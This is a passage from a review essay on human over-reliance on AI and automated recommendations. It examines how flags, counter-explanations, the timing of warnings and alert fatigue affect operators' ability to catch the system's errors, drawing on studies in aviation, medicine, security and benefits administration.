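In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions whose true answers are surprising. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants from a defeater.

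Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil at about 213 million people and the continent at 430 million, which is only about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation, 83% of those that had a consistent one, and about 73% of those that had none. The contradictions seem mainly to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanation.

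These contradictions arose by chance when the researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to defend wrong answers, so the comparison rests on three questions that may have differed in other ways. The explanations of right answers contained no contradictions, so every contradiction marked a wrong answer, but only a quarter of the explanations of wrong answers contained one. Contradictions may become rarer as models improve. A designer could make them more useful by adding software that finds the two conflicting statements and shows them side by side, so that the operator doesn't have to notice them in a paragraph.

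Sources give operators a way to check an answer, but people often don't use them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap is probably because more careful participants were more likely to open sources. Opening a source also roughly doubled the time spent on a question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes.

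### Telling people how a system tends to err

A designer can also describe a system's weaknesses in advance. In the mine-detection experiment by Knocton and colleagues, students who knew the aid's false-alarm rate trusted it more than those who did not, so telling people about errors need not put them off a system.

The students who knew the rate also learned that a setting with fewer false alarms might find fewer mines. In principle, they could have used this to search unmarked images more carefully at the strict setting, where about one in five contained a mine, compared with about one in nine at the loose setting. Even so, they were no better at finding mines than the uninformed students, probably because they still had to recognise a mine in a noisy sonar image without help.

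More specific descriptions have done better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a research review, describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read about the kinds of case where an AI system tended to fail. These descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three fields. An operator can check whether the current case fits such a description.

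General warnings have the weakest and most mixed record in the review. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed ChatGPT's advice when making diagnoses. Spearing and colleagues found that a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions with 400 people in total: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that only implied an answer. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not help people choose when to rely on the model. Some participants became more confident after relying on it inappropriately.

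Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Most of the studies they review measured only reliance, so an ineffective warning may have failed at any of these steps. People may not have become sceptical, or they may have been sceptical but had no practical way to check. The results from Spearing and colleagues fit the second pattern, since people became more sceptical but the false statements still influenced them.

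### Something to check, and the ability to check it

A warning can change decisions even when it gives operators nothing to check. Confidence labels gave the vehicle students nothing to check, yet the students rejected more of the "somewhat confident" recommendations. The plant operators, however, mostly ignored yellow alerts. Bare warnings about a particular case mainly make people more or less willing to accept a recommendation, which helps in some cases and hurts in others. Operators need evidence to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and the better results came from displays that led them to it, such as raw data for doubtful alerts or links to sources. None of these experiments compared the same warning with and without a pointer to the evidence, on both right and wrong recommendations, so the case for adding a pointer is plausible but indirect.

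A benefits office could replace the warning "low confidence" with "The system has little data on applicants with seasonal income. Compare the yearly total with the tax record." The tax record should be on the same screen.

Even a good pointer helps only if the operator can do the check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with two kinds of task. In one experiment, 80 students each answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test, with predictions from ChatGPT-5. In the other, students each solved ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options, with predictions from older models. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of the ten items. The researchers counted a "recovery" when a student rejected a wrong prediction and chose the right answer.

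| Task | What students saw with the prediction | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic | Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Puzzles | Explanation by the AI | 84.2% | 16.2% |

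Recovery stayed below 50% in every condition. Students solved only 24.6% of the puzzles without any AI, so many who doubted a wrong prediction would have replaced it with another wrong answer. Low recovery therefore doesn't show that most students trusted the AI blindly. With 20 students per condition, the differences on the puzzles were not statistically significant, though those on the logic questions were.

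The AI's explanations helped students accept right answers and correct wrong ones on the logic questions, but in the Theta experiment explanations made wrong answers more convincing. A likely reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to judge the explanation. A reader can compare each step with the passage, but can check an explanation about the population of Brazil only against outside facts. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations helped less with the puzzles because students had to translate the words back into shapes.

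The probabilities helped little on the logic questions, where ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. In those cases, displaying the probability amounted to endorsing the error. The probabilities were more informative on the puzzles, but students didn't make full use of them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, rather than the students' 60.5%, if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and kept the student's answer otherwise.

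The software would have recovered from slightly fewer of the AI's errors than the students did, 31.2% against 37.5%. Its advantage came from agreeing with 95% of the AI's right answers, many of which students had overridden. The calculation reuses the same students' answers, so the gain might be smaller with new data. Still, the result suggests that a confidence signal can be as useful for showing operators when to accept a recommendation as for showing them when to doubt it.

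## Choosing the moment and the cases

Seeing a recommendation beforehand may change how an operator reads the evidence. The life-support students who misremembered the nitrogen flow had seen the aid's wrong diagnosis first. A designer can show the evidence before the recommendation, beside it, after the operator has given an answer, or only when the operator is about to accept the recommendation. The designer also has to choose in which cases to show it, because a counterargument that helps someone who trusts the system too much may only slow down someone who doesn't.

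### Before the recommendation

If operators see the evidence first, they can form a view that the recommendation then confirms or contradicts. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger et al., 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to pick an airport when something went wrong in flight, using one of four versions of a tool that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and the fuel left on arrival. One version showed this list only once the emergency began, and another also recommended up to three airports. A third, "continuous support", ran throughout the flight and marked possible problems in yellow or red, but recommended nothing. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations.

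In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the tool recommended diverting to Hanover. It did not account for the other aircraft that would divert there. Zhang and colleagues counted the pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

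Only recommendations shown alone led to significantly more over-reliance than the list did. Groups of eight are too small to show whether continuous support is safer than a recommendation. The marks also misled some pilots. The tool showed slightly wet runways in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways fine. Evidence shown before a recommendation therefore needs a threshold as much as a flag does.

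Early evidence helped most in emergencies that pilots had prepared for. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, far from most airports. Six of the eight pilots with the combined version used the recommendation to confirm a plan they already had, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. They also decided 82 seconds sooner on average, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Preparation helped less after an engine failure, because pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on. It also helped less when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing.

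This kind of support suits work with quiet periods and foreseeable problems. A benefits official who opens a new file every few minutes has no quiet period, but could still read the applicant's records before the score appears.

### Beside the recommendation

In the experiments on opposing arguments and reliability warnings, most displays put the evidence next to the recommendation. This arrangement is the easiest to build and the fastest to use, since the operator can compare the two at a glance. It is best suited to cases where automation bias is weak.

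The drawback is that everyone sees the flag, including operators who were going to reject the recommendation anyway. Those operators don't need the flag when the recommendation is wrong, and when it is right, a mistaken flag reinforces their error. Operators also read the evidence with the system's answer already in mind.

### After the operator has answered

A commit-first design asks operators for their own answer before it shows the recommendation. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two other cognitive forcing functions, one that slowed the decision down and one that let people choose whether and when to see the recommendation. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), the three designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs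 that reduced it most. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) report in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* that the designs did not eliminate over-reliance.

Some of the pilots asked for a commit-first design. One captain compared it to holding back his opinion when working with a first officer, who tends to agree if the captain speaks first. The Hamburg scenario offers a little support for this design. Three of the eight pilots who were shown only recommendations ignored them and thought for themselves. Two of these three considered the traffic at Hanover, while none of the other five did.

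Committing first works less well when the answer is written text. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people each write eight customer-support answers from a reference document, with help from a language model that sometimes invented facts. In one condition, people wrote their own answer before seeing the model's. Forcing designs improved the overall quality of the answers but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented facts. People often added the model's text to their own answer when it was already right, even if the two conflicted. An operator making a yes-or-no decision can't combine answers this way and has to choose one.

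The main drawback of committing first is the time it takes. If an operator needs a minute to form an opinion, doing so for 1,000 recommendations takes nearly 17 hours, compared with 6.75 hours for checking every flag at the loose setting in the earlier example. Asking for an opinion only on the 135 flagged cases would take 2.25 hours, but operators would soon learn that they are asked only about flagged cases, so the request would itself work as a flag.

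An early answer also lets the software compare it with the recommendation. If the two differ, the operator already has a reason to stop and think. If both are wrong in the same way, a flag may be the only way to reveal the error.

### When the operator is about to accept

The system can also show a flag only after the operator presses "accept". The flag then interrupts only operators who are about to follow the recommendation, so it cannot strengthen a wrong rejection.

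This saves few interruptions, because operators accept most recommendations. Suppose that, without a flag, operators reject 20% of the wrong recommendations among the 135 flagged cases and 5% of the right ones. The software would show about 122 flags. Precision would fall from 30% to 26%, because the operators had already caught some of the errors. If they caught 60% of the errors unaided, precision would be only 15%. A designer should therefore estimate the chance of error from recommendations that operators were about to accept, not from all recommendations.

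A late flag also means reopening a decision that people consider finished. This is probably tolerable for a rare, well-supported flag on a serious decision, but in routine work people could easily start dismissing it out of habit.

### Counter-explanations for people with high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason chose the cases by how much the operator trusted the system. In their experiments, each person worked through 30 problems in the same way:

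1. The person answered alone.
2. The person saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer.
3. The person learned which answer was right and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Lay people with a university degree answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each condition. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time when its confidence was calibrated. Only lay people used the overconfident version, which was right 64% of the time. Without help, lay people were right on 67% of the questions and doctors on 74% of the cases, so neither group had a strong reason to trust the AI far more than themselves.

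Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how often they accepted its wrong diagnoses and rejected its correct ones. They accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then added counter-explanations, three or four sentences written by GPT-4o that kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons to doubt it. For example, when the AI correctly diagnosed a seven-year-old with acute laryngitis, the counter-explanation was that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis. One group never saw counter-explanations, another always did, and a third saw them only after reporting trust above 8.

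Among people with trust above 8 who had initially disagreed with the AI, the trust-dependent counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% and raised accuracy by 8–20%, depending on the setting, and all of these gains were statistically significant. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. With the overconfident AI, people with high trust did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

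The combined rate of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by up to 36%, more than over-reliance alone fell in any setting, so in at least one setting people must also have accepted more of the AI's right answers. Perhaps people become more confident in a right answer when the best objection they see is weak. For example, when the AI correctly answered that water dissolves salts because of its strong polarity, the objection was that low pH might help with some salts.

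These results have three limitations. The analysis left out every problem on which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because people almost always kept those answers, so it does not cover errors that the operator and the system share. The figures also pool problems from different people, so someone who often reported high trust counts more than someone who rarely did. When Srinivasan and Thomason calculated averages per person, most of the high-trust and low-trust groups had fewer than ten people with enough cases to include. Finally, people who saw the explanations supporting the AI's answer, described below, had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. If the same rule applied to counter-explanations, the wait may account for some of their effect.

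#### Pauses and support for low trust

In another experiment with lay people and the calibrated AI, a pause alone did help. People with trust above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before answering, which reduced over-reliance and improved their final decisions. For people with trust below 5, the software displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the recommendation, although the AI was not doing any extra reasoning. This message didn't reduce under-reliance, and designers should avoid it anyway because it misleads the operator.

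An explanation supporting the AI's answer reduced under-reliance by 13–31% among people with low trust. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low and opposing ones when trust was high gave better results than using either kind alone. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this combination only with the calibrated AI.

They then repeated the science task with a real language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group.

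| | No explanations | Explanations that depend on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56% | 42% |
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65% | 44% |
| Correct decisions at either extreme | 58% | 68% |

Here the model answered each question ten times, and the counter-explanation was its reasoning from a sample that had reached the other answer. If all ten samples agreed, there was no counter-explanation. People therefore saw one only when their trust was high and the samples disagreed, which makes it closer to a flag for disagreement than an objection written on demand.

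#### Measuring trust

All of this depends on people reporting their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of inferring it from behaviour and outcomes instead. One used the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, and another was a model trained on 45 earlier sessions. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the reported ratings. None of the methods scored above 0.5 at detecting very high or very low trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the hit rate.

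Asking people to rate their trust is more reliable and did not seem to change their behaviour. Final accuracy was 62% among people who rated their trust and 60% among people who did not. But participants learned the right answer after every problem, whereas a benefits official may not learn for months whether a fraud label was right. An official's trust rating would probably reflect habit or the system's reputation more than its record.

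Very high trust is also appropriate if the system is nearly always right. An operator's trust affects what they are likely to do with a wrong recommendation, but it doesn't indicate whether a particular recommendation is wrong. A designer who uses trust to choose cases should also use a signal that the recommendation may be wrong, so that confident operators don't see objections to recommendations that nobody has reason to doubt.

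### Reflection Machines

A Reflection Machine questions operators before they act. Its simplest questions are not defeaters, but Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection Machines*, proposed a version for doctors that would base questions on the weakest evidence for the chosen option, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and tests not yet done that could change the answer. A question based on the strongest evidence for the alternative is a rebutting defeater phrased as a question.

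Haselager and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tool that predicts whether patients with chronic back pain will benefit from surgery. A 40-year-old man had pain that spread to both legs after he walked 500 metres and went away with rest. The tool gave him a 28% chance of benefiting from surgery, so the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. The pain persisted, and a physiotherapist eventually suspected a narrowed spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation the man had no symptoms. A general question might have led the surgeon to the same idea, but a question that mentioned the leg pain would have been more likely to.

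Neither Haselager and colleagues nor Fischer and colleagues, who sorted possible questions into types, tested whether the questions improve decisions. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged the logic of a claim better when an explanation was phrased as a question, such as "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?", than when it stated that the headache meant flu. The experiment tested how well people judge arguments, so it doesn't show whether such questions improve doctors' decisions.

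Jovchevski and colleagues answer several objections to Reflection Machines:

- **They take too long.** Jovchevski and colleagues agree that the questions do not suit decisions made within seconds. But they point out that many dangerous jobs have slower stages, such as planning a military mission or reviewing a diagnosis, where there is time for questions.
- **People will click through them.** They accept this risk too, and note that checklists and required justifications share it. Their remedy is to ask for answers specific to the case, vary the follow-up questions unpredictably, and respond to what the operator wrote. They add that over months, the operator and the program may adapt to each other until the questions stop being a challenge.
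- **The questions may be biased or miss the point.** They reply that a Reflection Machine gives no facts for operators to defer to.

The reply about time is sound, and designers can act on it by putting the questions into the slower stages. Requiring detailed answers could plausibly keep operators from clicking through, but it also adds work, which makes the questions less practical for routine cases. The reply about bias holds only for questions that don't refer to data. "Why did you discount the leg pain?" implies that the patient has leg pain and that it matters, and an operator may accept both assumptions. Questions that refer to data need the same checks as any other flag.

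### Wording alerts under time pressure

When people have only seconds to decide, a long warning takes up time they need. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether a spoken alert can leave out details that the listener already knows. Some alerts named the problem more fully than others, such as "drone 3, battery low" rather than only "battery low". None told people what to do, since the only possible response was to click on the problem.

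The 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers, six for each of four drones, and clicked when one became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. Beforehand, a briefing told participants about either most or a few of the coming problems. For one group, the assistant named problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. For the other group, it shortened alerts about problems the listener could work out and used the time it saved for other problems.

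| | Full alerts | Adapted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected after a detailed briefing | 82% | 86% |
| Problems detected after a sparse briefing | 75% | 86% |
| Problems missing from the briefing that the assistant announced | 38% | 94% |
| Latest problems that the assistant announced | 0% | 83% |

The gain was significant after a sparse briefing but not after a detailed one. People understood short alerts nearly as well as full ones, finding a correct target after 95% of short alerts and 98% of full ones. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to work out a short alert once it had ended, but short alerts were over a second quicker to say, so people still clicked about half a second sooner, counting from the start of the alert.

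Das and colleagues point out that the adapted assistant differed in its wording and in which problems it announced and when, so the short alerts alone may not explain the gain. The assistant also had exact information about what each briefing contained, whereas a real system would have to estimate what an operator knows. One participant enjoyed working out what the short alerts left out, while another felt that doing so slowed them down.

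Applying this to defeaters takes some caution, because every alert in the experiment reported a real problem. An operator who hears a flag also has to judge whether it is false, and a missing detail could make that harder. Das and colleagues' results support leaving out what the operator certainly knows, such as the name of the only aircraft under discussion. An urgent flag should still identify its subject whenever confusion is possible. If Cox's account of the reassigned track number on the Vincennes is right, "descending" was a true answer about the wrong aircraft. In a crowded sky, it is worth taking an extra second to say "the contact from Bandar Abbas is climbing."

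## Limiting alert fatigue and workload

A flag that is useful on its own may be much less useful as the thirtieth flag of the day. Hospitals have the longest record of this problem, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and wrong doses while they enter an order. These alerts question the doctor's own choice instead of a machine's recommendation, so doctors may resist them more than operators resist doubts about a system, but reading and judging an alert takes much the same effort in both cases.

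### How many overrides were justified

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. In a hospital described in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

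Overriding a useless alert is correct, so the override rate alone can't show whether anything went wrong. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors compared the reasons for overrides with guidelines and patients' charts, and judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The table shows figures from one outpatient study in the review. The last column is the share of alerts that clinicians overrode multiplied by the share of those overrides that were inappropriate.

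| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Dose for patients with weak kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but reviewers judged most of the allergy overrides appropriate and most of the kidney overrides inappropriate. These judgements depend heavily on the setting and the reviewers. In a hospital study by the same lead researcher, reviewers rated 62% of interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 12% here. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports 68% for a sample of 496 interaction overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The clinics it studied had already removed many unimportant alerts. All five studies in the review that looked for harm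 to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

Some overrides are also reasonable. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 60% of the time. Their most common reason was that they planned to repeat the measurement. Others wanted to read the chart or talk to the patient first.

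### Overload, desensitisation and discounting

Operators can become less responsive to flags for three reasons. They may receive more flags than they have time to process (overload). Repetition may dull their response even when they have time (desensitisation). Or they may have learned that most flags are false and sensibly give each one less attention (rational discounting). Overload calls for fewer flags at a time, desensitisation for changing or rotating them, and discounting for better precision.

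Ancker and colleagues studied alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in New York. Each clinician typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for example that a vaccine was due, and about 1,000 drug alerts. They accepted about 19% of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of alerts that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

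The number of patients and visits made no difference, so general busyness does not explain the pattern. The effect of several reminders about one patient is consistent with overload, but the effect of repeats could equally come from clinicians discounting alerts that seldom contain new information. The data are observational, and clinicians with sicker patients receive more reminders and may have better reasons to postpone them. Other evidence on volume is mixed. The 2006 review found no relationship between the number of alerts and the override rate across studies, but in a randomised trial of public health messages, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

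The evidence that clinicians become desensitised to alerts over time is weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a reminder about flu vaccination. Late in the season, more patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But in another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found no such decline for an alert about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts every year from 2020 to 2024.

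The painkiller alert was rare, appearing about 2,400 times in five years, and this may be part of the explanation. Acceptance also depended heavily on whether the alert added anything. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts about patients with a record of taking these painkillers before, and 96% of the others. "Patient tolerated before" is a common reason for overriding drug alerts of all kinds.

Discounting probably accounts for a large share of the overrides, since reviewers considered so many of them justified. It also fits the slow but nearly optimal responses to low-precision warnings that Getty and colleagues observed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly describes over-reliance as often a rational trade-off between the effort of thinking and its benefit. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* had stopped using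 poor alerts altogether, "so there's no fatigue involved there". But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to dismiss true alerts too.

### Security analysts and AI agents

Analysts in security operations centres monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, and an even smaller share of their alerts point to real problems. Ndichu and colleagues describe how these analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole categories of alerts, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on the severity scores their tools assign. An attacker who knows these habits can hide among the alerts that nobody reads. This risk exists only in fields with an adversary, but benefit fraudsters could exploit a known suppression rule in the same way.

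People who supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own, now have a similar problem. Agents ask permission before some actions, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. A permission request appears whether or not anything is wrong, so it is even less informative than a weak flag. Adding a real defeater to one request in fifty would help little if users had already learned to click "approve" without reading.

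### Rerunning the loose-or-strict example

The worked example for setting a threshold assumed that operators correct 70% of flagged errors at both settings. Suppose instead that the larger number of flags at the loose setting tires operators, and they correct only 40% there.

| | Loose, steady response | Loose, fatigued | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 recommendations | 135 | 135 | 49 |
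| Errors corrected | 28 | 16 | 21 |
| Right answers overturned | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| Net corrections | 23.25 | 11.25 | 20.05 |

The loose setting loses its lead once the correction rate falls below 62%. If operators who dismiss more flags also overturn proportionally fewer right answers, net corrections at the loose setting rise only from 11 to about 13. The fall from 70% to 40% is steep but plausible. A 30% relative drop, like the one Ancker and colleagues found for each additional reminder per visit, would leave the correction rate at 49% and net corrections at about 15.

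An operator who handles 200 recommendations a day would see 27 flags at the loose setting and about 10 at the strict one. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a study of British nurses with similar alert volumes. Nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those with fewer than 10, and overrode more alerts. Part of this evidence is self-reported, and wards with many alerts may differ in other ways, so the study does not establish a safe limit for other jobs.

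### What operators do when there is no flag

Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which is acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is acting as if all is well when it is silent. This is a narrower sense of reliance than in "over-reliance on a recommendation." In principle, compliance should depend on how often there is a problem when the alarm sounds, and reliance on how often there is none when it is silent.

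*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Some had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one of two alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these missed 32 of the 40 failures but never gave a false alarm, and the other caught all 40 but raised 32 false alarms. These students knew which type of error to expect.

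| Alarm | Seconds to respond to a failure the alarm caught | Sensitivity (d′) over all trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) | 3.0 |
| Perfect | 0.41 | 3.2 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 2.6 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 2.0 |

Misses did not affect compliance, since students whose alarm missed problems responded to a real alarm as quickly as those with a perfect one. False alarms slowed the response and reduced reliance. When the alarm with many false alarms was silent, the gauge was always safe, so students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Instead they apparently kept checking it, and their steering suffered. Their average tracking error in the seconds before any alarm was 243, compared with 131 or less among students with a perfect alarm or none. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole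 system. However, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving experiments in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate.

False flags can therefore also reduce the attention operators give to unflagged cases. But a precise detector creates the opposite problem. Operators learn that its flags mark errors, conclude that unflagged recommendations are fine, and stop checking them. Any error the detector misses can then become an omission error. Dixon's students still caught 95% of the failures that the miss-prone alarm failed to report, but they knew the alarm missed failures and saw it happen constantly. In an office, misses may be rare, and often nobody points them out.

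By contrast, the medical students tested by Lyell and colleagues missed dangerous prescriptions far more often when the software's checks failed to flag them than when it did no checking. One of the missed errors was potentially lethal. The students knew when the software wasn't checking, but nobody had told them which types of error it looked for when it was. The false alerts in the same cases may also have distracted them.

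Expecting a check later can have a similar effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-movement study in which people who searched images before software marked suspicious areas looked at less of each image than people who expected no help. A flag that appears only when an operator is about to accept a recommendation could encourage the same carelessness in the first reading.

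#### Whether to announce "no defeater found"

Operators can justifiably relax somewhat when a recommendation has no flag. In the worked example, 5% of all recommendations are wrong, but only 1.2% of unflagged ones are wrong at the loose setting and 2.1% at the strict one. These averages are misleading for types of error the detector cannot detect. If it cannot detect a missing residence permit, for example, the absence of a flag does not change the chance of that error.

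If operators used to catch 20% of unflagged errors through their own checks and now catch none, net corrections fall from 23 to 21 at the loose setting and from 20 to 16 at the strict one. With fatigued operators, the loose setting falls to 9. The strict setting still does better than a loose setting that tires people, but complacency reduces net corrections more at the strict setting because more errors go unflagged there.

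A message that the checks found nothing could encourage this complacency, and operators may read more into it than the designer intended. The closest evidence comes from a study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, in which 259 hospital clinicians decided on treatment for patients with breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. On the decisions where the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw those predictions. For another group, the software withheld the doubtful predictions and displayed "the model defers to you".

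Withholding the AI's prediction recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without any AI. The effect was particularly strong among those who had not used AI in their practice. Everyone in this group had first confirmed that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a "no defeater found" message, but their results suggest that even a neutral notice can shift decisions.

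When the system shows nothing, operators can't tell whether its checks found nothing or never ran. Lyell and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters. A notice that lists the checks avoids the problem. It can be a small, fixed status line, such as "Address and tax record compared. Residence status not checked." The line should change conspicuously only when a check fails to run. A green tick on some 900 of every 1,000 recommendations would add nothing, and operators would soon stop reading it.

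Organisations can also keep some ordinary review of unflagged cases. In his simulation of SNAP food benefits, Chohlas-Wood varied the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged. When that share fell from 100% to 60%, the number of states and territories that reached the simulation's target dropped from 21 to 17 if reviewers checked only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also checked risky unflagged cases.

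### Remedies and their measured effects

The evidence for most remedies is thin, and much of it concerns override rates instead of errors.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by severity | People acted on 99% of red alerts and 31% of yellow ones in a laboratory | Real errors with a low rank go unread |
| Passive or optional display | Students called up optional marks on 34% of images | Most people don't look |
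| Suppressing repeats | Acceptance was 10% lower for each 5-point rise in the share of repeats | A correlation, and some repeats work |
| Retiring flags nobody acts on | Pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% | Operators may be wrong to ignore them |
| Grouping similar flags | Analysts' workload fell by 90% | A wrong label affects the whole group |
| Fixed daily budget | Simulations only | Real flags disappear on bad days |

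**Ranking by severity** puts the most serious flags first, but a flag's value also depends on how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. Ndichu and colleagues report that security centres need to combine severity with other facts, such as the importance of the machine involved. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems*, only single-site studies support tiered alerts in medicine.

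**Passive display** puts a flag in a side panel or behind a button, where it interrupts nobody. The 34% figure comes from Kunar's experiment, in which untrained students searched breast images for rare cancers and could choose whether to see the computer's marks. In her second experiment, participants missed fewer cancers when the marks always appeared after a first search than when they appeared immediately, and false alarms did not increase. Optional display therefore suits weak evidence that an operator can safely miss. A defeater strong enough to change the decision should appear without a click.

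**Suppressing repeats** is the remedy that Ancker and colleagues favour. When a clinician had overridden a drug alert for a patient, the same clinician overrode 99.9% of its repeats, so suppressing these would lose almost nothing. Suppressing repeated reminders would lose more, because clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode only 88% of its repeats, so about one repeat in eight succeeded. A sensible rule is to hide a flag that the operator has already answered until something relevant changes, such as the dose, a test result or the person handling the case.

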